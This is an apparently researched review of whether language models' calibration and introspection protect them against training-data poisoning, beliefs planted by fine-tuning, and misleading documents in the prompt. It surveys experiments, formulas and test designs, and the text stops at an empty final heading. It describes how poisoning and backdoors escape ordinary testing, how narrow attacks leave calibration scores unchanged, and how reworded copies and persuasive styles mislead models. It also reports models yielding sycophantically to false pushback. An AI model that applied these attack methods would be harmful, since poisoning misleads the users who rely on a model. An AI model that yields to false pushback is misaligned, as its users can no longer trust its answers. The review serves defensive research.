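# Whether metacognitive accuracy protects language models against data poisoning and planted misinformation

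## What metacognitive accuracy, poisoning and planted misinformation are

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. It answers questions using parametric knowledge, which is what training stored in its weights, and the text in its input. Either source can contain false claims, sometimes because someone planted them. In psychology, metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. For a language model, metacognitive accuracy means how well its signals about its own knowledge match the facts. These signals include its confidence, its decisions to abstain, and its reports on its own processing. It is an open question whether greater metacognitive accuracy makes a model harder to mislead, and few researchers have measured both accuracy and resistance to misinformation in the same models.

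In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, treat 450°F as the standard oven temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. One method used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), chosen as the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts written by another model. The other was synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, in which they trained the model further on 40,000 machine-written documents that take the false claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 false claims, and with either method the model usually applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often dropped it, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept it, except for some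 claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge. Extra reasoning made little difference. After the same kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B mentioned 350°F as common advice partway through its reasoning but still settled on 450°F.

What could a better sense of its own uncertainty change for such a model? With the false text in the prompt, the model still has 350°F in its weights. If it gives that answer high confidence, and its confidence is usually right, it has a reason to distrust the text. After fine-tuning, 450°F comes out of the same weights as every other answer. Confidence then helps only if the planted answer carries some mark, such as a lower probability or a trace of where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, raise the possibility directly: more capable models have stronger prior knowledge and better introspection, so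 false beliefs could get harder to install. They worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and left the idea untested. (By "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if a claim were true.)

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model is 75% confident in each of a few hundred answers, about three quarters of them should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity.

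The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N the number of answers in all. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

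| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 65% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.08, and every gap reflects overconfidence. A second model that also gets 67 of the 100 right but reports 67% confidence in all 100 answers has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

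AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, detects the difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is random and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The overconfident model in the table scores about 0.64 and the perfectly calibrated one scores 0.5, so AUROC and calibration rank the models in opposite orders. In a real example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5 was plainly overconfident on multiple-choice questions but had an AUROC of 0.778.

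The distinction matters for false input because a model deciding whether to accept a correction has to estimate how reliable its particular answer is. That requires discrimination, since an average success rate doesn't show which answers are reliable. ECE is also an average over all questions, so a falsehood aimed at one narrow topic can leave it almost unchanged.

AUROC mixes a model's skill at the task with its skill at monitoring its own answers, so some researchers borrow the M-ratio from psychology. It divides a measure of how well confidence tracks correctness by a measure of task ability. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the information the answers drew on. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly reverse order. Which model appears to have better metacognition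 can therefore depend on the measure used.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several main ways. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so they can use the probability it assigns to its answer. With open-ended questions, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". They can also ask it for a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Finally, they can train a probe, a small predictor that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it processes text) to estimate whether the answer will be right.

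These readings often disagree. According to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do. Stated percentages are also crude. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that when researchers asked models for a number from 0 to 100, over 75% of the answers fell on three values.

Probes can do much better, though it takes some care to see what they pick up. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy before answering factual multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After fine-tuning with a probe, the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics held out from training. But much of what the models had learned was to track the consistency of their own answers, which the study defines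 as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy (the spread) of the probabilities over the M answer options. Suppose a model puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, and its chance of being right is 0.01. On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence tracked true accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training set.

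Yax and colleagues explain this by noting that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They did not plant any falsehoods, so the result bears only indirectly on poisoning. Still, if an attacker makes a false answer consistent, it will appear reliable on the signal that carries over best to new topics.

### Introspection and the origin of a belief

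Introspection is a different ability. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their example is sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that has just written a wild sentence can correctly report that its temperature was high.

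*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) argues that this definition is too broad, since anyone who reads the sentence can make the same guess. It proposes requiring privileged access, which means that the model should judge its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and sentence. The temperature reports fail that standard because, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises the finding, they follow the style of the text and not the actual setting.

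*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four criteria for introspection from Jack Lindsey. The model's report must be accurate, and it must change when the internal state changes. The state's influence on the report must stay inside the network, so a model that notices something odd by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. The report must also come from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also excludes self-modelling, where a model predicts how it would respond in some situation. Such a prediction relies on knowledge of facts about the model and need not involve any access to its present state.

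The most important report for misinformation is the source report, a statement of where an answer came from. If a document in the prompt gives 450°F, a model can attribute the figure to that document without introspection. If the figure came from fine-tuning, nothing in the prompt shows its origin, so a reliable source report would require introspection in the strict sense. A model could therefore be very good at citing its prompt but unable to trace what it learned in training.

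### Three routes for false material

Data poisoning means inserting chosen material into training data to change what a model says or does. An attacker can do this without controlling the training, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. Some poisoning installs a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.

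Planting a fact by fine-tuning takes more control than poisoning, since the person planting it has to run the training. In the research literature, this is usually a safety researcher who wants a model with a known false belief, for example that it is not being evaluated. The falsehood ends up in parametric knowledge, as it does with poisoning, so these experiments are a useful stand-in for poisoning. However, the share of training data about the false claim is very different. Half of the training mix in the cake experiment concerned a single claim, and an outsider could hardly reach that share by adding pages to a web-sized collection.

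Text in the prompt, such as a retrieved web page, an uploaded file, a system prompt or a user's assertion, does not change the model's weights. It directly affects the model only while it remains in the context window. If the model had already learned the true answer, it still has that answer to compare with the text.

Training can also change how a model treats its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in a labelled slot in the prompt before its document. They then put new false facts in the slot. The original model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. This share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

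### Three meanings of protection

Protection most plainly means that the model does not adopt the falsehood, but it can also mean, more weakly, that the model adopts it and flags the problem. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests on unmodified Qwen3-8B, the model followed a false fact in its prompt in 30% of responses and did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. Most of the responses that followed the false fact therefore named its source. A careful reader then knows what to check, but the model has not warned that the claim is false, and naming the source does not help a program that acts on the output automatically.

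A model may also represent a claim as false internally without saying so in its answer. Sutradhar and Roger decoded the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms came up often when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt, but rarely when a fine-tuned model processed the false fact planted in it. Slocum and colleagues instead used a standard truth probe, which mostly classed both prompted and fine-tuned falsehoods as true. It is therefore not settled how far models internally represent prompted falsehoods as false.

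The last meaning is recovery, in which the model adopts the falsehood but drops it when challenged. In the push-back test by Sutradhar and Roger, a user asks about the claim, then says that reliable sources contradict it, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The falsehood counts as surviving only if the model asserts it initially and after both rebuttals. Beliefs produced by per-fact fine-tuning survived best.

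A model does badly on that test by refusing to change its answer, but refusing would be right if the model had started from the truth and the user were lying. Resistance therefore has to mean keeping a correct answer under false input while still accepting valid correction. A model that accepts every correction, true or false, recovers quickly from a planted falsehood but adopts new ones just as quickly.

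### How good model metacognition is now

In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that current models are generally weak to moderate at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They also find that models are often overconfident and that their introspection is fragile. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers inject into their activations, but not reliably. Larger models usually do better, though there are few comparisons.

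Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used games rather than self-reports, because a model trained on so much human writing can produce convincing introspective talk without introspecting. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model with usable confidence should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on an earlier test, controlling for surface cues such as topic and question length. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. It came close to 0.5 for the best model when he replaced correctness with the spread of the model's answer probabilities, which suggests that models have an internal signal and make partial use of it. The signal itself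 was not strong, with AUROC values for token probability between 0.5 and 0.75.

Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised a team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

In his Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it must predict what it would have said. The best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Newer models tended to do better in both games, and the newest in the study dates from August 2025, so today's models may well score higher. Neither game involved false material planted in training, and a bare statement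 that an answer was wrong is very different from a persuasive document.

Training can improve at least one part of this quickly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, worked on faithful calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence, which they estimate from agreement across repeated answers. The model writes several answers to a question with a confidence score for each sentence. It also predicts how faithful those scores are. The method compares this prediction with the measured faithfulness:

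Z = 1 − (predicted − measured)²

When an answer is more faithful than average, training multiplies the part of the learning signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z. This part can therefore count up to twice as much if the model also judges its own answer accurately.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets. Llama's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and Qwen's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. After reinforcement learning without the self-judgement term, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen 0.51. Two much larger commercial models scored lower than the models trained with that term, even with a prompt designed to help them. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

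These are large gains, but a model can be faithful and still wrong, for example by giving the same wrong answer every time and reporting 95% confidence in it. If fine-tuning had fixed 450°F firmly in the weights, a perfectly faithful model would report that figure with high confidence. For Llama, the Brier score, which measures the error between intrinsic confidence and correctness, fell from 0.33 to 0.26, while the plainer reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.20.

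Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that base models are often well calibrated and that the later training that makes them helpful tends to worsen their calibration. OpenAI published calibration curves in its GPT-4 report, but Hu and colleagues found no major model release since then that explicitly evaluated calibration. Anyone who wants to know whether better-calibrated commercial models are also harder to mislead therefore has to measure both properties.

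## The theoretical case for and against protection

The idea that self-knowledge could protect against misinformation comes from research on people. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) cite a 2007 study in which Petrocelli and colleagues distinguished knowing what one's attitude is from feeling that it is valid, and found that each predicted resistance to persuasion. Psychologists also study source monitoring, the ability to tell where a memory came from. People can discount a claim that came from an advertisement only if they remember its source.

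Neither finding automatically applies to language models. People can feel that an attitude is valid when it is wrong, so they may also hold on to confident errors. On sources, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell words they had produced from words they had been shown. The models recognised their own words every time, because those words were still in the context window. This is little evidence of whether a model can trace something it learned in training to its source.

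### Updating by the right amount

Bayes' rule makes the argument for protection exact. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and a new document changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false)

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the document supports the claim. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to the claim that 450°F is the standard temperature for baking cakes. It then reads a document from a source that asserts such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. The document is nine times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise from 2/98, or about 0.02, to about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. The model should take the claim more seriously but still answer 350°F.

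To get this right, the model needs a good estimate of its own prior knowledge. If it had wrongly given the claim a 20% chance at the start, the same document would have raised that to 69%, and the model would have switched to the false answer.

The model also needs a good estimate of how reliable the source is. An attacker's page contains the claim whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the model's belief. Suppose the model suspects that attackers wrote half of all pages like this one. The ratio is then (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 1.7, and the claim's probability rises to about 3%.

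### Copies and independent sources

Suppose the model reads three such documents. If their sources are independent, the odds grow by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and the probability of the claim rises to about 94%, so the model should change its answer. If the second and third documents are copies of the first, they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 16%. A model with a perfectly calibrated prior of 2% could still misjudge the claim badly, because its prior contains no information about which documents are copies.

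Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the exact rule in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They trace every report to the separate observations behind it and count each observation once, however many reports repeat it. They also allow for uncertainty about a source's reliability. If a model starts out knowing nothing about a source's reliability and then sees c correct and w incorrect reports from it, the next report in favour of a claim multiplies the claim's odds by (c + 1) / (w + 1). A record of eight correct reports and no incorrect ones gives the factor of nine used above.

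Several separate observations from one source fall between copies and independent evidence, because they share whatever is wrong with that source. With the same record of eight correct reports, the formula gives these results:

| What the model has read | Factor on the odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 9 | 16% |
| Three copies of one document | 9 | 16% |
| Three separate observations from one source | 165 | 77% |
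| Three documents from independent sources | 729 | 94% |

An instruction to count each source once is therefore too crude. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested it on problems with a known exact answer. Two sources each gave three reports, and the prompt stated how reliable and dependent the reports were. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse. The added error (0.044, as a mean squared distance) equalled the error of the rule itself, so both models must already have been almost exactly right without the instruction. Strong models can evidently do this arithmetic when they are told how reliable and dependent the reports are.

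Outside such tests, nobody gives the model those facts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models news reports about invented people, so that prior knowledge could not help. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of false claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that the reports were reprints of a single wire story made no significant difference to either model.

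Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three copies and none when the note was included. It accepted all of them when the three reports were worded differently. An attacker can easily vary the wording, and the text-matching software that Metales and colleagues used to find copies linked none of the articles that three language models had rewritten.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* does not measure calibration, so its results apply only to the part of the argument about sources. They also may not hold for every model, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models it covers heavily discount exact repetitions. It also reports that models change how much weight they give a message based on its claimed source, even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim, and an attacker can exploit that too.

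### What a confidence figure leaves out

Even a perfect confidence figure does not always determine how far a belief should move. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. After k heads in n tosses, an observer who starts with no preference should predict heads with probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50% estimate for heads. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to about 51%. Calibration tests measure only what Li and colleagues call the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, and not its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth.

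A source's reliability is a quantity of this kind. A source with 89 correct and 9 incorrect reports has the same expected reliability, 90%, as the one with 8 correct and none incorrect. But three separate observations from the source with the longer record would raise the probability of the cake claim to 92% instead of 77%, because the longer record leaves less doubt about how reliable the source is.

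Li and colleagues measured how much weight nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, gave an existing belief against new evidence. A belief based on 64 coin tosses should count as much as 64 new tosses. It counted as much as 20 to 53 when the models saw the list of tosses, and 9 to 151 when they saw only a summary of the counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range narrowed to 58 to 67 in both cases, but their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Coin tosses are very different from planted facts, and the experiment had no attacker, but it shows that a model can hold the right estimate and still react to new evidence by the wrong amount.

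### Calibrated to poisoned text

So far the model has had a sound prior to set against a false document. Poisoned training data can remove that prior. Ordinary training adjusts a model to give high probability to the text it sees, and the same process tends to produce calibration. Suppose a share f of the training texts that answer some question give a false answer, and the model gives that answer probability q. Its average loss on those texts is

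L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = f. If ten genuine pages answer the question and an attacker adds ninety false ones, the model does best by this measure when it gives the false answer a probability of 90%. It is then perfectly calibrated relative to its training text, since 90% of the pages contain that answer. Because the attack has changed the belief and the confidence together, it leaves no discrepancy that the model could detect.

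Real models can word the same answer in many ways, so the theory needs an extra step. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could lower its loss simply by reducing its confidence. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it is about to give. As they expected, base models (models before any instruction training) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning, so the chatbots people use lack even this guarantee.

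The calibration guarantee always refers to some distribution of questions and answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster. If someone falsified the rainfall records from which the forecaster learned, the forecasts would be calibrated to the false records instead of the actual weather. Kalai and colleagues prove their results for error-free training data, but note that base models may reproduce factual errors in their corpus. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that training gives well-calibrated confidence when the training data represent the true task distribution. Poisoning violates that condition for the questions the attacker chooses.

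There are two possible replies. First, genuine text usually outnumbers the poison. With 990 genuine pages against ten false ones, the same formula gives the false answer 1%, so the danger is greatest on obscure topics with few genuine pages. Second, a model does not learn each question separately, and a false claim may fit badly with everything else it has learned.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested something close to the second reply by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only copies frequencies should give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size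 gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was one rule of a different type, for which the correct solution received 55.6%. An attacker who repeats a single false claim creates consistent errors, which these models mostly failed to filter out. But the models were tiny and the false rule did not contradict a large body of other knowledge, so the reply could still hold for larger models.

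### A narrow attack barely changes calibration

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. An attacker then poisons the training data so that 50 of the right answers become wrong while the confidence stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls to 85% and ECE rises to only 0.05, even though the model now gets all 50 targeted questions wrong.

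The attack can even improve the calibration score. If the model had started out underconfident, with 85% confidence in answers that were right 90% of the time, its ECE would have been 0.05. The same attack would lower its accuracy to 85% and its ECE to zero.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, would catch some of these attacks. It requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups of questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) proposes it because ordinary calibration can average out opposite errors, such as overconfidence about academic citations and underconfidence about state capitals. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example of a group. If 200 of the 1,000 questions were medical, with 180 originally answered correctly, and all 50 targets were among them, accuracy in that group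 would fall to 65% and the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 25 percentage points. But someone has to choose the groups in advance and know the right answers, and an attacker can aim at a topic too narrow to have its own group.

### Why training need not record the source

Remembering that a belief came from an unreliable website could still protect a model, but the ordinary training objective doesn't require this. The model is trained to predict the next token. If the website's name isn't in the text, the model never has to predict it and can't use it to predict other tokens.

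Suppose two training sets contain exactly the same text in the same order, including a page with no sign of its origin. A medical journal published the page in one case, and an attacker published it in the other. With the same starting weights and random choices, training produces the same model in both cases. Its report of the page's origin will be wrong in at least one of them, so introspection cannot reveal who published the page.

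Real pages often contain signs of their source, such as a site name, a byline or a distinctive style. A model can learn these signs when they help it predict what comes next, and it may then associate a claim with a type of source, though this is weaker than remembering a particular document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) note in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that standard pretraining neglects attribution. They inserted an identifier into each document and then trained models to give it along with the answer, so that the models would cite the documents they had learned from. Other training methods teach models how reliable different sources are, but these also need some marker of the source in the data.

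The case for protection is stronger for false text in the prompt than for false text in the training data, because the prompt gives the model at least some signs of where the text came from.

### Resistance and stubbornness

A test that contains only false claims would be misleading, because a model that never changes its answer would pass it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models switched to an answer that a user suggested, and how often they switched when the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed the trustworthy source much less often (27% against 98%), so the first comparison alone could overstate its robustness.

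Training can produce the same confusion. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, the model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when given good evidence. The two tendencies may not always be so closely tied, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that they separate once models have enough space to finish their reasoning. It recommends publishing correction rates alongside the rates at which models give in.

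Prior knowledge can also make a model reject true updates. Metales and colleagues tested claims that contradicted facts the models knew. Some claims were false, and others were legitimate updates to facts that had changed. After three differently worded reports, phi4 accepted 25% of the false claims and 28% of the updates.

Good discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, should in principle help protect a model against planted misinformation. It lets the model keep its right answers and give up its wrong ones even when false and valid corrections look equally convincing. A model that is highly confident about everything would resist false corrections just as well, but it would reject valid ones too. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe how signal detection theory, the statistical framework behind the M-ratio, distinguishes the two cases by measuring discrimination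 separately from a general tendency towards confidence.

However, suppose the model gives a wrong answer 98% confidence, and its answers at that confidence are nearly always right. It can then reasonably reject a true correction that has weak support. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right.

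### What a fair test needs

These arguments suggest that a good experiment has to measure metacognition before the attack. Poisoning can change a model's confidence along with its answers, and persuasion can damage calibration during a conversation, so a later measurement would partly reflect that damage. When the poison is in the pretraining data, there is no earlier trained model to measure, and the natural substitute is a twin model with the same design and training data but without the poison.

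A test of metacognitive accuracy should cover the same subject as the attack but use different questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports that models' confidence is more informative in some subjects than in others, and that it was least informative in science and technology for all four models covered. Good metacognition about sport might therefore be weak evidence that a model resists false claims about chemistry.

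The attack should include both false and valid corrections, with similar wording and apparent support. Otherwise a model could succeed by recognising a suspicious style, which is useful but doesn't depend on metacognitive accuracy. The evaluation should report results on the targeted questions separately. To test the argument about sources, it would also need to compare copies of one report with independent reports.

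Knowledge is the hardest thing to control for. A model that knows more has stronger priors, so it may resist better without judging itself any better. An experimenter can reduce this problem by testing resistance only on questions that every model answered correctly beforehand, and using a separate set of initial mistakes to test responses to valid corrections. Accuracy is also a poor measure of metacognition. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* found that the rank correlation between accuracy and the information in models' confidence was −0.80 on one question set and zero on another. With only four models, neither figure is precise, but neither supports the assumption that accuracy and metacognition rise together. The M-ratio is not a sure remedy either, since *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the claim that it is independent of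 task skill.

Studies need to control for model size separately, because larger models differ in many ways at once and are not reliably harder to persuade. Comparing a few models from different companies cannot separate these influences. A stronger design would take one model, train a copy of it to judge its own answers better, check that the copy knows the same facts, and then attack both. Such a pair could come from training one copy with the reinforcement learning method that rewards accurate self-judgement and another with the plainer version of that method. If the copy with better self-judgement kept more of its correct answers under attack and accepted at least as many valid corrections, that would be direct evidence of protection.

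## Experiments with false documents in the prompt

The simplest way to test resistance is to ask a model the same question twice, first without a document and then with one that may contradict its answer. When the document contradicts the knowledge stored in the model's weights, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The test imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers.

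The two most important outcomes are wrong adoption and correct adoption. In wrong adoption, the model answers correctly without the document but switches to a false answer from it. In correct adoption, the model answers wrongly without the document but switches to a true answer from it. A study needs both rates to distinguish a model that resists false answers from one that rarely changes its answer, even when the document is right.

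Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, did this for 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They took a text that answered each question and altered the answer, slightly in some versions and absurdly in others. On its own, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, although the reference figure was 30 mg. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 mg or 45 mg, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg. Over all the questions, the six models behaved as follows:

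| Model | Wrong adoption | Correct adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often. A model can therefore resist false corrections without rejecting more true ones. The figures are mainly of historical interest because these models date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have used the same design.

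### Whether confidence goes with resistance

Wu and colleagues also found that, in all six subject areas, models switched to the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own first answer. A given model is therefore more resistant on questions where it is more confident.

This doesn't prove that confidence causes the resistance. A model with good knowledge of a subject will give its answer a high probability, but it will also have learned other facts that contradict a false document, and those could explain the resistance. It also doesn't show that accurate confidence helps, since misplaced confidence would block true corrections in the same way.

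Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, ran the link in reverse and used resistance to estimate confidence. They gave models a classification question and then repeated it with misleading text that pointed to each of the other possible labels. They measured how unstable the first answer was with

μ = (1/k) × Σ (confidence in the new answer, counted only if the answer changed)

where k is the number of misleading prompts. If two out of four prompts change the answer, and the model gives the new answers 90% and 70% confidence, μ is (0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.4. First answers with a μ of 0.2 or less were often right more than 80% of the time, and accuracy fell sharply as μ rose. By lowering the confidence of unstable answers, Jawad and Caragea cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7% on average, over seven benchmarks and six models.

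So a model's resistance to misleading prompts on a question helps indicate whether it knows the answer. The method changes only the confidence figure, not the answer, so it doesn't test whether calibration protects a model. It could also fail on poisoned knowledge, since a firmly planted answer might survive misleading prompts as well as a true one.

Besides a model's confidence, wording that has little to do with evidence can affect whether it accepts a false claim. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false facts in 19 styles to 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both denied the true fact and affirmed the false one. Appeals to an authority persuaded models more than most styles did, and hedged claims or reports of someone else's belief persuaded them less, which is reasonable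 if the wording reflects how good the source is. But models were also persuaded more often by commands to remember the false fact, a formal tone and the kind of language adults use with small children. These styles add no evidence, and an attacker can use any of them.

Larger models and instruction-tuned ones tended to follow the false statements less. Du and colleagues used only false statements and did not measure calibration, so their result can't show whether these models were better at judging the statements or just less willing to change their answers.

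### Using confidence to choose between memory and document

A better test is to give a system a confidence estimate, let it use the estimate to choose between its own answer and the document's, and see whether it chooses better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal situated faithfulness, meaning that a model should answer correctly whether or not the document is right. They score it as

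situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) / 2

A false document can't help a model answer a question whose answer it doesn't know. A model that knows 70% of the answers can therefore answer at most 70% of questions correctly with false documents, and can reach at most 85% on the combined score.

They compared two ways of using confidence. In the rule-based approach, the model gives its own answer and the document's answer separately, and a program picks one by a fixed rule, such as keeping the model's answer if its confidence is above 50%. In the self-guided approach, a prompt warns the model that the document may be wrong, and the model itself weighs the two answers. The self-guided approach worked better for the GPT models, beating the usual method of adding the document to the prompt by up to 24.2 points for GPT-4o and 17.8 points for GPT-4o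 mini. The rule-based approach worked better for Llama 3 8B, which suggests that this smaller model had a usable confidence signal but reasoned poorly with it.

Huang and colleagues improved that reasoning through training. For each question, they had Llama write one argument for the right answer and another for the wrong answer, which they told it was right. They then trained it to prefer the argument for the right answer. Its accuracy rose by 8.9% on average, and it also improved on datasets it had not been trained on.

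These gains are averages over true and false documents, so they don't show how correct adoption changed. GPT-4o's gain probably came mostly from false documents. If a model already answers 90% of questions correctly with a true document, perfect use of true documents can add only five points to the combined score. The warning in the prompt could also explain part of the gain, regardless of the model's confidence.

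#### A confidence for each stated fact

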